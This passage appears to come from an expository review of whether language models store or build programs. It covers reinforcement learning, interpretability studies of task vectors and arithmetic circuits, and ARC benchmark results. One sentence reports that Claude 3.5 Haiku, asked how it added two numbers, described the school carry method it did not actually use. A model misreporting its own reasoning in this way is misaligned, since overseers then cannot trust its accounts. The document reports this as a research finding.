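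The interpreter needs this blending to search efficiently. It also needs separate codes and step-by-step execution, as an ordinary program does. When Macfarlane and colleagues removed either one, accuracy on new problems fell from 97 percent to between 1 and 5 percent.

The learned language is still very limited. It has no conditions, so a program cannot do one thing for some lists and another for the rest. Its operations also cannot take a number as a parameter, so "add 2" and "add 3" need separate codes or repetition. The language therefore cannot express a general routine for adding the k largest entries.

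GridCoder 2 improved from 10 to 80 percent and the interpreter from 17 to 91 percent without any change to their weights. Both already had the parts, and they gained a way to try arrangements of them and compare the results with the examples. This is strong evidence that a network can fail on a new combination even when it has the necessary programs.

### Does reinforcement learning add programs?

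Search can also take place during training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a problem, a checker scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make successful answers more likely. Developers use this method heavily to improve language models at mathematics and programming. Since it can only reward answers that the model has produced, it might only make the model more likely to use programs it already stores.

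Yang Yue and colleagues argued for this view in 2025. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), Yue's team compared models before and after reinforcement learning while increasing the number of attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with many attempts the original (base) models caught up or overtook them. Yue's team concluded that the base model sets the limits of what the trained model can do.

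Suppose a base model solves a certain problem in 1 percent of attempts and reinforcement learning raises this to 60 percent. Given 500 attempts, the base model has a 99.3 percent chance of succeeding at least once, so the trained model's advantage almost disappears. On this account, reinforcement learning guides the model to the same program in fewer attempts.

The argument depends on limiting the number of attempts. A language model gives nearly every sequence of symbols some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would write nearly every program, as would someone typing at random. Saying that a program was "already in" the base model is informative only if the model can write it within a reasonable number of attempts.

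Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this by teaching Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, 25 functions they had written to change a piece of text. They gave the functions meaningless names. `func_15` puts each letter between « and », and `func_16` removes any character that repeats the one before it. Applied to "aab", `func_16(func_15(x))` gives «a»«a»«b», while the reverse order gives «a»«b». After the model had learned the functions one at a time, the researchers hid the definitions and used reinforcement learning to train it to predict their outputs. They then tested it on combinations of functions that they had left out of this second stage.

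Further training on single functions brought accuracy on them to about 90 percent but left accuracy on combinations of three near zero. Training on pairs raised accuracy from 5 to about 30 percent on combinations of three and from 1 to 15 percent on combinations of four, although the model had practised neither. When the researchers instead trained the model to imitate its own correct answers on the same pairs, its accuracy on combinations of three never exceeded 2.6 percent.

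The base model did not catch up on the harder problems when given more attempts. With combinations of five functions, the trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points on the first attempt to about 25 after roughly a thousand. With one or two functions, the gap shrank with more attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict. When the base model failed on combinations of three, it had mostly ignored the combination or misread its order, while the trained model had usually followed the order but made a mistake in one of the functions.

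The prompt in these tests states which functions to apply and in what order, so the model doesn't have to work that out. A number puzzle called Countdown requires the model to find the combination itself. The player has to combine given numbers to reach a target, for instance making 26 from 3, 5 and 7 as 3 × 7 + 5. Yuan and colleagues taught a model the basics of Countdown but gave it reinforcement learning only on combining text functions. It scored 35 percent on puzzles with three numbers, compared with 17 percent without reinforcement learning and about 20 percent with reinforcement learning on single functions only. The skill of combining carried over to a new subject, but only in a model that knew the basics of that subject. A model that had practised combining text functions but never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

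### Problems the base model never solved

Sun and colleagues chose problems that the base model never solved, so there were no successes to reinforce. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The factory can read and remove a colour from the front of the tape or paint a colour at the end. They invented a written language for describing these factories and explained it in the prompt. In one family of problems, the factory had to accept every tape that contained a particular pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

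Qwen3-4B, a model from Alibaba with 4 billion weights, solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each. If its attempts are treated as one sample, its average success rate was probably below 1 in 4,000. Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't improve the model, because every answer failed and so none earned more reward than another. The researchers therefore first gave partial credit for each test that a factory passed. After about 100 steps of training, they switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For another 450 steps, the model solved fewer than 1 percent of the problems. Its success rate then rose sharply, and by the end of training it solved all the test problems.

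For practical purposes, the model could now write programs that it could not write before. But the test problems came from the same family as the training problems and differed in the pattern to look for. The model may have worked out one general method during training and then filled in the colours for each test problem, which is what Chollet calls fetching a template. The result is good evidence that reinforcement learning can add a program to the store, but weaker evidence that the trained model can invent one for a new kind of problem.

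Even adding a program depended on having suitable intermediate steps for learning it. On a harder family of Manufactoria problems, giving partial credit never led to a complete solution. In another experiment, practice on a related type of pattern matching prepared the model for the original problems, but practice on equally difficult problems about comparing numbers did not.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) could see new parts appear because they knew all of their model's training data and could check every step it wrote. They trained a transformer from scratch on rules for rewriting strings of letters, such as a rule that shortens "dff" to "b". The model then had to reduce a long string to a single letter while writing at most 256 tokens. Solving the harder problems with the ordinary rules took too many steps to fit within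 that limit.

On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, the model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge several rules into one step. For instance, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", then "bae" can become "a" directly. It reused such shortcuts on other problems, so training had in effect done library learning inside the weights. With a longer limit, the base model might have solved the problems using the ordinary rules, but it lacked the merged rules that make a short solution possible.

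This experiment also suggests why imitation works less well. The reward depended on the final letter and the format, so an answer could succeed despite an invalid step. Imitation copies everything in a successful answer, including the mistakes. Abdulsalam and colleagues' reinforcement learning method compares successful and failed answers to the same problem, and reduces the probability of steps that are more common among the failures. Both models tried many shortcuts, but the one trained by imitation kept far more invalid ones.

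### Reconciling the results

Yue and colleagues' finding probably holds for problems that a base model can already solve sometimes. Reinforcement learning on these problems puts little pressure on the model to develop new abilities, and giving the base model more attempts closes most of the gap with the trained model. The other experiments found new abilities on problems that the base model almost never solved. The average score on a benchmark with many easy problems and a few hard ones may not reveal such gains.

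Success also depends on whether training rewards combining skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), an earlier study by several of the Manufactoria researchers, reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy on each above 69 percent, but the models rarely solved problems that needed two of them together. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the absence of combined problems in training, and their own results with single functions support that explanation. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also reports that practice on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks, although practice on combined tasks improves the separate skills.

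Programs may be an exception. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to write simulations of bouncing balls, with separate problems for features such as gravity or a moving box. Its success rate on problems that combined two features rose from near zero to between 60 and 70 percent without practice on combinations. They suggest that a programmer can merge two pieces of simulation code fairly mechanically, whereas combining two mathematical skills often takes a new idea. Qwen also only had to write the merged program, which a computer then ran, while Yuan's model had to carry out every function itself. But success stayed near zero on problems with a different kind of motion, such as a ball that repeats exactly the same path. A fully general simulator should handle such motion, so the programs may have been less general than their other scores suggest.

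*Select and Improve* (2026) appears to contradict Yuan and colleagues. Its models had the separate skills for a type of algebra problem, but reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems did not help them at all. It helped a great deal if the models had first seen worked examples of chains of two. The length of the first chains used in reinforcement learning may explain the different results. Yuan and colleagues began with pairs, which their base model sometimes got right, so there were successes to reward. A model that starts with chains of three to five may never succeed and so never receive a reward, as with Qwen3-4B on Manufactoria before partial credit was introduced.

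Later work tests models on less familiar combinations. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reuses 24 of Yuan's functions but varies how results pass between them, so a function may receive one earlier result or two joined together. Some of the test patterns do not appear in training. The paper reports that reinforcement learning improved performance on unfamiliar recombinations of familiar steps, while training on worked examples tended to confine models to patterns like those they had seen. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found that models trained on Countdown could also handle more numbers and new arrangements of the calculation. The models learned balanced arrangements, such as (a + b) × (c − d), before deeply nested ones, and continued to have trouble with nesting on the right, as in a − (b × (c + d)).

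Reinforcement learning can therefore do what both sides describe. It makes a model more likely to produce solutions it already knows, and it can build new parts or a general habit of combining parts when a series of partial successes leads there. How often it builds either in ordinary training is much less certain. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a study of mathematical problems by Qin and colleagues in which reinforcement learning mainly made models more reliable at carrying out solutions they already knew, while weak planning limited them on newer problems.

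### From small models to large ones

Successes in small models are easier to generalize than failures. If a transformer with known training data learns to combine functions, then transformers are not limited by their nature to looking things up. If an eight-layer transformer fails to write a new kind of program in one attempt, a larger one may still succeed, especially if it can reason in steps and run its code.

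Small experiments can also make success look easier than it is. Ouellette's search had 34 primitives. The instruction set for a later experiment had 45, and could express at most 18 of the tasks in a public ARC training set. GridCoder 2 solved 15 of these, or 1.5 percent of the whole set. Adding enough primitives to express the rest would also enlarge the search. Macfarlane and colleagues expect a similar problem, and name the amount of computation needed for search as a main obstacle to using their system on harder tasks.

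Voigt and colleagues suggest that large models score well on coding tests because their training data is so large that almost any test problem resembles something in it. That could be true, but a large and varied training set might also teach a model more general ways of combining parts. Both explanations predict high scores, and an experiment with arithmetic programs cannot distinguish between them.

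*Composition-RL* (2026) gives some direct evidence about size. It joined problems into chains, where each answer supplies a value for the next problem, and trained models with reinforcement learning on either single problems or chains of two. The table shows average accuracy on chains of three.

| Weights in the model | Trained on single problems | Trained on chains of two |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3 | 69.4 |
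| 8 billion | 46.4 | 73.7 |
| 14 billion | 70.1 | 80.4 |
| 30 billion | 58.5 | 78.4 |

Training on combinations helped models of every size. With it, the smallest model did almost as well as the 14-billion-parameter model trained only on single problems. The larger models had an advantage, but a small model could gain part of it from training on the right problems.

Even so, these models had already trained on large collections of text that the experimenters did not control. Abdulsalam and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they repeated their experiment with Qwen3-4B, this time on simplifying logic circuits. Reinforcement learning again led to valid shortcuts. The model produced them within 16 attempts, whereas before reinforcement learning it had rarely produced them in 1,024. The researchers knew that the small transformer's training data had contained no such shortcut, but for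 Qwen3-4B they could show only that the model had been very unlikely to use one.

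## Evidence from inside the models

Chollet described a language model as a database of vector programs. Researchers can partly check this description by examining the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. In a transformer, each word or fragment of the input has its own vector, a list of numbers that every layer updates. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier positions. Neurons, units that respond to particular patterns, then process the information at each position. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines what the model writes next.

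Researchers can record these vectors or change them partway through the computation to see whether the answer changes. Changing them gives better evidence than recording them, because a vector may reflect a task without affecting the answer.

### Vectors that call up a task

A model given "hot → cold, up → down, big →" will usually continue with "small", although the prompt contains no instruction to find opposites. In 2023, two groups found that a model's middle layers condense such examples into a vector that can make the model perform the same task in other prompts.

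Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, gave models examples such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green", followed by a dummy query, "Plum →". They copied a middle layer's vector at the last arrow. They then gave the model only "Corn →", replaced the arrow's vector with the copy, and let the remaining layers compute the answer. If the vector represents the task, the answer should be "Yellow". Across 18 tasks with one-token answers, this method kept 80 to 90 percent of the accuracy the models had with the examples. Without the examples or the copied vector, the models reached only 10 to 20 percent.

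The inserted vector could override the examples in the prompt. In one test, the prompt's examples paired each list with its last item, but the vector came from examples that paired each list with its first. The model gave the first item 78 percent of the time.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, also identified which attention heads carry the task. They ran prompts with correct examples and averaged each head's output at the final position. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed a consistent task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the correct prompts. If the right answer became more probable, that head carried information about the task. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, they selected the 10 most influential of 448 heads. The sum of those heads' average outputs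 on a task is that task's *function vector*.

The researchers then added the function vector about a third of the way through the layers while the model processed a new prompt with no examples. Average accuracy on six tasks, such as finding opposites and naming capitals, rose from 5.5 to 57.5 percent in GPT-J and from 8.2 to 83.8 percent in the largest Llama 2 model. These figures cover only queries that the model answered correctly when it had ten examples. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. With the English-to-French vector, GPT-J completed "The word 'daily' means" with "tous les jours" instead of "every day".

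This is the most literal support for Chollet's picture, but the vector resembles his program key more than a program. Adding it in the late layers has little effect, which suggests that it triggers a computation in the layers that follow. Todd and colleagues compare it to a function reference, which identifies a stored routine for a computer to run.

Later work found limits. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors worked in Alibaba's Qwen3 models but not, so far, in Google's Gemma 3. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, argue that a task vector acts like a single example made by blending the examples in the prompt. They predicted that task vectors would therefore fail on certain one-to-one mappings, and confirmed this in real language models. Inserting several vectors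 into a prompt that contained examples improved performance on a range of tasks.

### Adding two functions together

Todd and colleagues also tried vector arithmetic, the kind that turns "king" into "queen", on functions instead of words. Given a list of countries, one vector made the model repeat the first country, another made it repeat the last, and a third made it name the first country's capital. Subtracting the first vector from the third and adding the second should produce a vector that makes the model name the last country's capital. For "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", the answer should be Paris.

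The table gives GPT-J's accuracy, in percent, on tasks that apply an operation to the last item in a list.

| Operation | Ten examples in the prompt | Vector taken from the combined task | Vector made by adding and subtracting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the capital | 32 | 15 | 60 |
| Name the company behind a product | 35 | 30 | 41 |
| Capitalise the word | 91 | 64 | 76 |
| Put the verb in the past tense | 89 | 18 | 29 |
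| Translate into French | 45 | 16 | 6 |
| Give the opposite | 25 | 2 | 7 |

Vector arithmetic can therefore combine functions, but not reliably. Todd and colleagues suggest that it works because the model chooses a word and transforms it in separate processes. They did not test two transformations in a row, such as finding a word's opposite and then translating it. The model could do most of the combined tasks to some extent from examples, so the new vector may have retrieved an existing program rather than created a new one.

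Adding vectors is also a poor way to represent programs in which order matters. The sum of a vector for sorting and a vector for keeping the last two entries is the same whichever is added first, so something else in the model would have to encode the order.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Arithmetic is a good test of what a stored program looks like, because a model could memorise answers, follow a general method or do something in between. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues examined four open models, mainly Meta's Llama 3 8B. Llama 3 8B encodes each whole number up to 1,000 as one token, so it has to produce a three-digit answer all at once.

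The researchers ran a problem such as 226 − 68 and replaced one component's activity with its activity on a different problem, such as 21 + 17. If the answer shifted towards 38, that component mattered. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5 percent of the layer's neurons, were enough to produce correct answers. Most of these neurons followed simple rules. One responded to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and made answers in that range more probable. Many such small increases together made 158 the most probable answer.

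When the researchers switched off all the neurons that followed one kind of rule, accuracy on problems fitting that rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent. It didn't fall to zero, partly because other rules still favoured the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", as opposed to a robust algorithm or memorised answers. The neuron count supports their view that the answers aren't memorised, because only about 3,200 neurons are important for addition, while there are about 500,000 additions in which both numbers and the answer are between 0 and 1,000.

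In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced similar calculations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a second network to imitate the model's neurons using 30 million features. Most features were inactive at any one time, and many responded to a recognisable idea. The researchers mapped how these features influenced one another, then tested their findings by changing the corresponding activity in the original model.

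For 36 + 59, the model used two routes at once. One added something near 36 to something near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other used only the last digits. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to a feature for answers ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, the correct answer. The rough estimate takes the place of carrying the one, since adding the tens digits without a carry would give 85. But when asked how it found the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, including the carry.

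The model looks up the last digit, much as most people know that 6 plus 9 ends in 5 without working it out. It gets the whole sum by combining a few memorised facts in a fixed procedure rather than looking it up, so its method is part lookup and part algorithm. Unlike the method taught in school, this procedure doesn't obviously extend to arbitrarily long numbers.

The parts are also reusable. The same last-digit feature was active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1995 (1959 + 36). Replacing that feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9 changed the prediction to 1998. When the model calculated (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 pushed it towards answering 9, but the rest of the expression led it to use 9 as an intermediate result and answer 27.

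Several later studies confirm that models share such parts between tasks. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found neurons for the last digit and the tens digit of a sum in Llama 3.1 8B. In the same model, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) identified 28 neurons in one layer that help both to add numbers and to reason about cycles such as the days of the week. *Assign and Add* (2026) studied a small model that adds either plain numbers or the values of named variables. The model apparently uses one addition circuit for both, with separate machinery to fetch the inputs, which is closer to a routine with parameters than to a collection of stored answers.

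Transformers are not inherently limited to these heuristics either. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), a small model trained on multiplication in a suitable format developed an explicit representation of the carry. The paper suggests that large models lack one because their training data never forced them to carry systematically. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that when numbers are single tokens, models can learn to add in several ways, depending on the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights. What a model stores therefore depends on how developers train it, as well as on which tasks it can do.

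### Two facts in a row

To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model can first find Texas and then its capital, or it can answer "Austin" directly because it has seen similar sentences. Lindsey and colleagues found both routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To test the two-step route, they suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". But they chose their examples from cases where their method worked, and it gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

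In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) looked for the middle step in a wider range of tasks. They projected the vector from each layer onto the model's vocabulary to see which words it most resembled. When Llama 3 3B had to find a word's opposite and translate it into Spanish, the English opposite appeared partway through the layers. When the model had to give the birth year of a film's director, it usually produced the year without a detectable trace of the director.

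The direct route was more common on tasks where adding the same vector to each input gave a result close to the final answer. On these tasks, the model apparently stores the whole combination as one step. Accuracy depended only weakly on the route, so a correct answer doesn't show whether the model combined two functions or used one.

Khandelwal and Pavlick found that models often failed to do two steps at once even when they could do each separately. On such questions, the smallest Llama 3 model failed 72 percent of the time. The largest, with 405 billion weights, failed 39 percent of the time, no better than the version with 70 billion. The failure rate was 49 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 18 percent for o4-mini, which reasons in writing before it answers. These two models may differ in other ways, but the result fits the theory that written steps let a model use one result in the next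 operation.

Part of the problem may be how models store facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises studies in which models found the middle item but their later layers often failed to use it. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained models on artificial facts, so they knew which combinations the models had seen. A standard transformer answered almost no two-step questions if the middle item had never had that role in a two-step training example. Texas has surely been the middle item in many of Claude's training examples, so the Dallas example is a much easier test.

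Zhang and Chen then designed a transformer that runs its layers twice and passes the middle item to the second run as an ordinary input word. When they trained it to predict only the answers, two of its three versions solved these questions almost perfectly. The parts were usable once the output of one step had the right form for the next. When they trained it to predict every word, as developers train language models, its accuracy rose and then declined, although it still stored both facts.

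Models can fail to combine two facts even when the prompt supplies both. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), each prompt contained three birth years and three links between people born in the same year, followed by a question that required following one link. Even after training on a trillion tokens, transformers with 8 billion weights were right only about half the time, compared with a third for guessing. Adding about 500 tokens of irrelevant text removed most of this advantage. These were research models with much less training than commercial ones.

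### Tracing answers to training documents

Researchers can also study which training documents a model relies on. They could remove a document, retrain the model and see how its answers change, but this would take far too much computation for a large model. An *influence function* estimates the result without retraining. It calculates how training on the document would change the weights, and how that change would affect the probability of the answer.

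In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied this method to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights. They gave each model 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones, which involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, or simple equations. For each question, they ranked 5 million pieces of training text (about 2.5 billion tokens) by their influence on the model's answer and written reasoning.

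For the smaller model, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55 percent of the factual questions but for only two of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, it appeared for 30 percent of the factual questions and none of the mathematical ones. The collection did contain answers to many of the arithmetic steps, but the influential documents for mathematical questions often showed a method instead. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 included documents that calculated a slope, in code or as a formula. Documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites with a lot of code, were ten times as common near the top of the rankings as in the training data overall.

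A document that influenced a model's answer to one slope question also tended to influence its answers to other slope questions, though not to factual ones. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models apply procedures learned from many documents rather than retrieving their reasoning. This is good evidence that the models don't recite the answers. But a slope formula is a template with four blanks, and filling them in with new numbers is exactly what Chollet means by fetching a program, so in that sense the result supports his account.

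The 5 million documents were a small sample of the training data, so rare documents with the answers might lie outside it. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it unlikely, partly because the influential documents were so clearly relevant. Their method also failed to find the answer among the top-ranked documents for nearly half of the smaller model's factual questions, so failing to find one for a mathematical question is weaker evidence than it seems.

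Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence functions by training small models with and without text that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern. They could then check whether influence functions picked out the text that had taught the model that fact or pattern. The documents the method ranked highly were relevant on average but did not always contain the fact or pattern. A slope program might therefore rank highly because of some related feature, such as its layout.

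Experiments that change the training data provide more direct evidence that examples of procedures teach reusable skills. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that training models first on abstract data generated by simple procedures helped them learn from ordinary language, code and mathematics. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) found that different kinds of procedural data improved different abilities.

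### Whether the arrangement was stored too

Suppose researchers found that a model used separate circuits for sorting, slicing and adding when it wrote `sum(sorted(xs)[-2:])`, and that it used the same circuits when writing other programs. This would show that the model had reusable parts, but not that it had worked out how to combine them. It might have memorised the order "sort, slice, add" from similar programs, and the same three circuits would be active either way. The Dallas example has the same problem. Replacing Texas with California shows that the second step can take a different input, but "find the state, then its capital" could be a stored template.

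A better test uses an arrangement that is unlikely to be in the training data. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave models sums whose answers were all one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, and then asked for 3 + 3. A model that follows the pattern should answer 7. All six models they tested could do this at least some of the time, and the best were nearly perfect after eight examples.

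The researchers traced the process in Google's Gemma 2 9B. As the model reads each example, it appears to calculate the ordinary sum, and some attention heads register that the answer given is different. When it reaches the new problem, other heads retrieve that difference and raise the answer by one. Each of these heads contributes only part of the increase. For instance, one makes the next number more probable, while another makes the previous number less probable.

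When Ye and colleagues replaced the output of six of these heads with their output on ordinary sums, accuracy on the altered task fell from 86 percent to zero, and the model gave the correct ordinary sum every time. They also found the same mechanism in base-8 addition and the shift cipher.

This is much better evidence of recombination than the Dallas example, because the model attached a second operation to ordinary addition after reading a few examples. But Ye and colleagues did not search the training data for similar tasks, and the model had to add only one simple step to a calculation it could already do. It also had to produce each answer immediately. A model writing a longer program can read back its earlier lines, and a coding agent can run them and correct its mistakes, but none of these circuit studies examined a model doing either.

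## The ARC puzzles as a test of making programs on the spot

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles in which a solver has to work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case. Chollet published it in 2019 with *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the paper in which he defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Each puzzle, or task, shows pairs of grids with up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, which a computer receives as the digits 0 to 9. In one of the public tasks, a grid with three rows becomes a grid with nine:

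```
0 7 7      0 0 0 0 7 7 0 7 7
7 7 7      0 0 0 7 7 7 7 7 7
0 7 7      0 0 0 0 7 7 0 7 7
           0 7 7 0 7 7 0 7 7
           7 7 7 7 7 7 7 7 7
           0 7 7 0 7 7 0 7 7
           0 0 0 0 7 7 0 7 7
           0 0 0 7 7 7 7 7 7
           0 0 0 0 7 7 0 7 7
```

The output has a copy of the input wherever the input has a coloured cell, and a blank square wherever it has a black cell (0). One line of Python does this:

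`np.kron(grid != 0, grid)`

The expression `grid != 0` marks each coloured cell with 1 and each black cell with 0. NumPy's `kron` function then replaces each 1 with a copy of the grid and each 0 with a blank grid of the same size. A program that copies the grid only where it finds a 7 would also fit this pair, but would fail on the task's other pairs, which use other colours.

The solver sees several pairs of input and output grids, plus one more input, and must submit the matching output with every cell correct. Because the solver submits a grid rather than a program, ARC tests program synthesis only indirectly, unless the solver chooses to write code.

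### Why Chollet expected stored skill to fail

According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a report on the newest version of the test, Chollet designed ARC to resist the memorization and retrieval that had made AI superhuman at games such as Go. Every task has its own rule, so a solver cannot memorize the answers. The rules rely only on ideas that people acquire very early, such as simple geometry and what counts as an object, so specialized knowledge shouldn't help either.

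Unique tasks rule out recitation but not retrieval, because a new task may use an old rule with different colours. Someone could also generate practice tasks from the same small set of ideas until few surprises remained. Chollet was aware of this. In June 2024, he told Patel he doubted that a language model would reach 80 percent on ARC within a year. He said that if one did, he would want to know how, because a model trained on millions of similar puzzles would still be relying on memory.

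The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs the test and its yearly competitions. It keeps some tasks secret because current models have almost certainly been trained on the public ones, including the one above. The foundation tests competitors' programs on a private set, with no internet access. It tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set, which it has not published but has to send to the companies' servers.

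### From brute force to thousands of Python programs

According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the best program in the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20 percent of the private tasks. It contained no language model. Its author wrote grid operations by hand, and the program tried chains of them until one turned every example input into the right output. Chollet later wrote that brute enumeration could reach 50 percent, a figure that probably combines the successes of many entries.

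Language models that answered directly did much worse. ARC Prize reports scores of 0 for GPT-3 in 2020, near 0 for GPT-4, and 5 percent for GPT-4o in 2024. The paper *ARC-AGI-2* notes that the largest language models grew more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, while the best score by any method stayed around 34 percent. This is some of the best evidence for Chollet's remark about a bigger GitHub, because these models were trained on far more code than the author of the 2020 program had read, yet they scored lower than that program's blind search through a short list of operations.

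Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, showed in June 2024 that GPT-4o already had much of the ability needed to solve ARC tasks. He had it write thousands of Python programs for each task, ran them on the examples, had it revise promising failures, and kept the programs that gave the right outputs. This solved about half of a set of public tasks. GPT-4o's score of 5 percent came from a different set of tasks, and Greenblatt also put a lot of work into his prompts, but the gap is too large for these differences to explain all of it.

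A model that rarely writes a correct program can still solve a task fairly reliably if it is sampled enough times. If one program in 1,000 is correct, 3,000 attempts have a 95 percent chance of including a correct one. Testing the programs on the example pairs then identifies it, provided that few wrong programs also pass. A blind search would need far more than 3,000 tries for most of these tasks, so the model's training greatly narrowed the search, even though its first guess was usually wrong.

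The 2024 competition entries made similar progress by training on each puzzle's own examples at test time. ARC Prize (2024) reports that the best score rose from 33 to 55.5 percent during the contest. Entries on a separate leaderboard, which allowed large commercial models and 1,000 times the computing budget, improved at about the same pace. Training on each puzzle evidently made up for having a much smaller store of programs.

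### o3 and Chollet's explanation of it

In December 2024, six months after Chollet expressed his doubt, ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on 100 semi-private tasks. With 6 samples per task, it scored 75.7 percent and used about 335,000 tokens per task. With 1,024 samples, it scored 87.5 percent and used about 57 million tokens per task. The larger run used 172 times as much computing power and roughly halved the number of failures.

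Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough. He still saw ordinary language models as stores of programs, but he credited o3 with recombining stored programs to fit a new task. In his account, the new program is the chain of thought, the reasoning steps that the model writes in natural language before answering. The model searches through many possible chains, probably with a second model judging which are promising, and then follows the steps itself.

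Chollet acknowledged that this account was conjecture. OpenAI had not explained how o3 worked, and it confirmed that the version it released in April 2025 was not the one ARC Prize had tested, so outside researchers could not check the conjecture on the system that earned the scores. A model that writes one long chain of thought and corrects its own mistakes might also behave much as Chollet described, without any separate search procedure.

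He had weaker evidence for his conclusion that "architecture is everything" and that more computing power could not have produced such results from GPT-4. Greenblatt had raised GPT-4o from a very low score to about half of the public tasks, mainly by using more computing power to generate and check samples. That is well short of o3's score, but it shows that the older model could also solve many new puzzles when it could try programs and discard the bad ones.

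Chollet also identified a weakness in programs written as chains of thought. A computer can test a Python program by running it on the examples, but another model has to judge a chain of thought, and may judge it wrongly. Berman's *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* describes a later solver that partly avoids this problem. The system first evolved Python functions, then switched to English instructions because the rules of harder puzzles were awkward to express in code. One model writes the instructions, another follows them on the example inputs, and the system scores the instructions by comparing the results with the example outputs. This test is less reliable than running code because the second model can misread correct instructions.

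The June 2024 forecast got the number wrong, at least at the expensive setting. Its reasoning may still be right, depending on what o3 had learned beforehand. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the o3 preview on 75 percent of the public training tasks, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with. At the cheaper setting, the preview scored 82.8 percent on the public evaluation tasks and 75.7 percent on the semi-private ones. It may have been more familiar with the public tasks, or those tasks may be easier.

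### Harder puzzles and smaller stores

ARC-AGI-2, which the foundation introduced in March 2025, keeps the grids but has more complicated rules. A person needs about 300 seconds on average for an ARC-AGI-2 task, compared with 30 for an original task, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that the best entry in that year's competition scored 24 percent at a cost of 20 cents per task.

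ARC Prize (2025) describes what it calls refinement loops as the main advance of the year. In these loops, a system proposes a solution, tests it and uses the result to improve the next attempt. The startup Poetiq provided a commercial example in December 2025. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that Poetiq scored 75 percent on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, about 15 points more than the previous best, by adding its own reasoning strategy to OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

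Several solvers had almost no stored knowledge. ARC Prize gave one of its 2025 awards to CompressARC, which starts with an untrained network for each puzzle and trains it on that puzzle alone to find the shortest description of the examples. It solved between 20 and 34 percent of the original tasks, depending on the set, and about 4 percent of ARC-AGI-2. Another award went to the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with about 7 million weights that repeatedly revises its answer. It solved about 45 percent of the original tasks and 8 percent of ARC-AGI-2. Both solved more of the original tasks than GPT-4o did when answering directly, with a tiny fraction of its stored knowledge.

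In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe AlexNot, which uses no neural network. It runs an evolutionary search for programs that compress the examples, guided by handmade detectors for things like objects. It solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, using about 30 seconds of processor time per task. When they combined it with the neural system that had won in 2025, the combination scored 31.53 percent on the competition leaderboard, which suggests that each system could solve puzzles the other could not.

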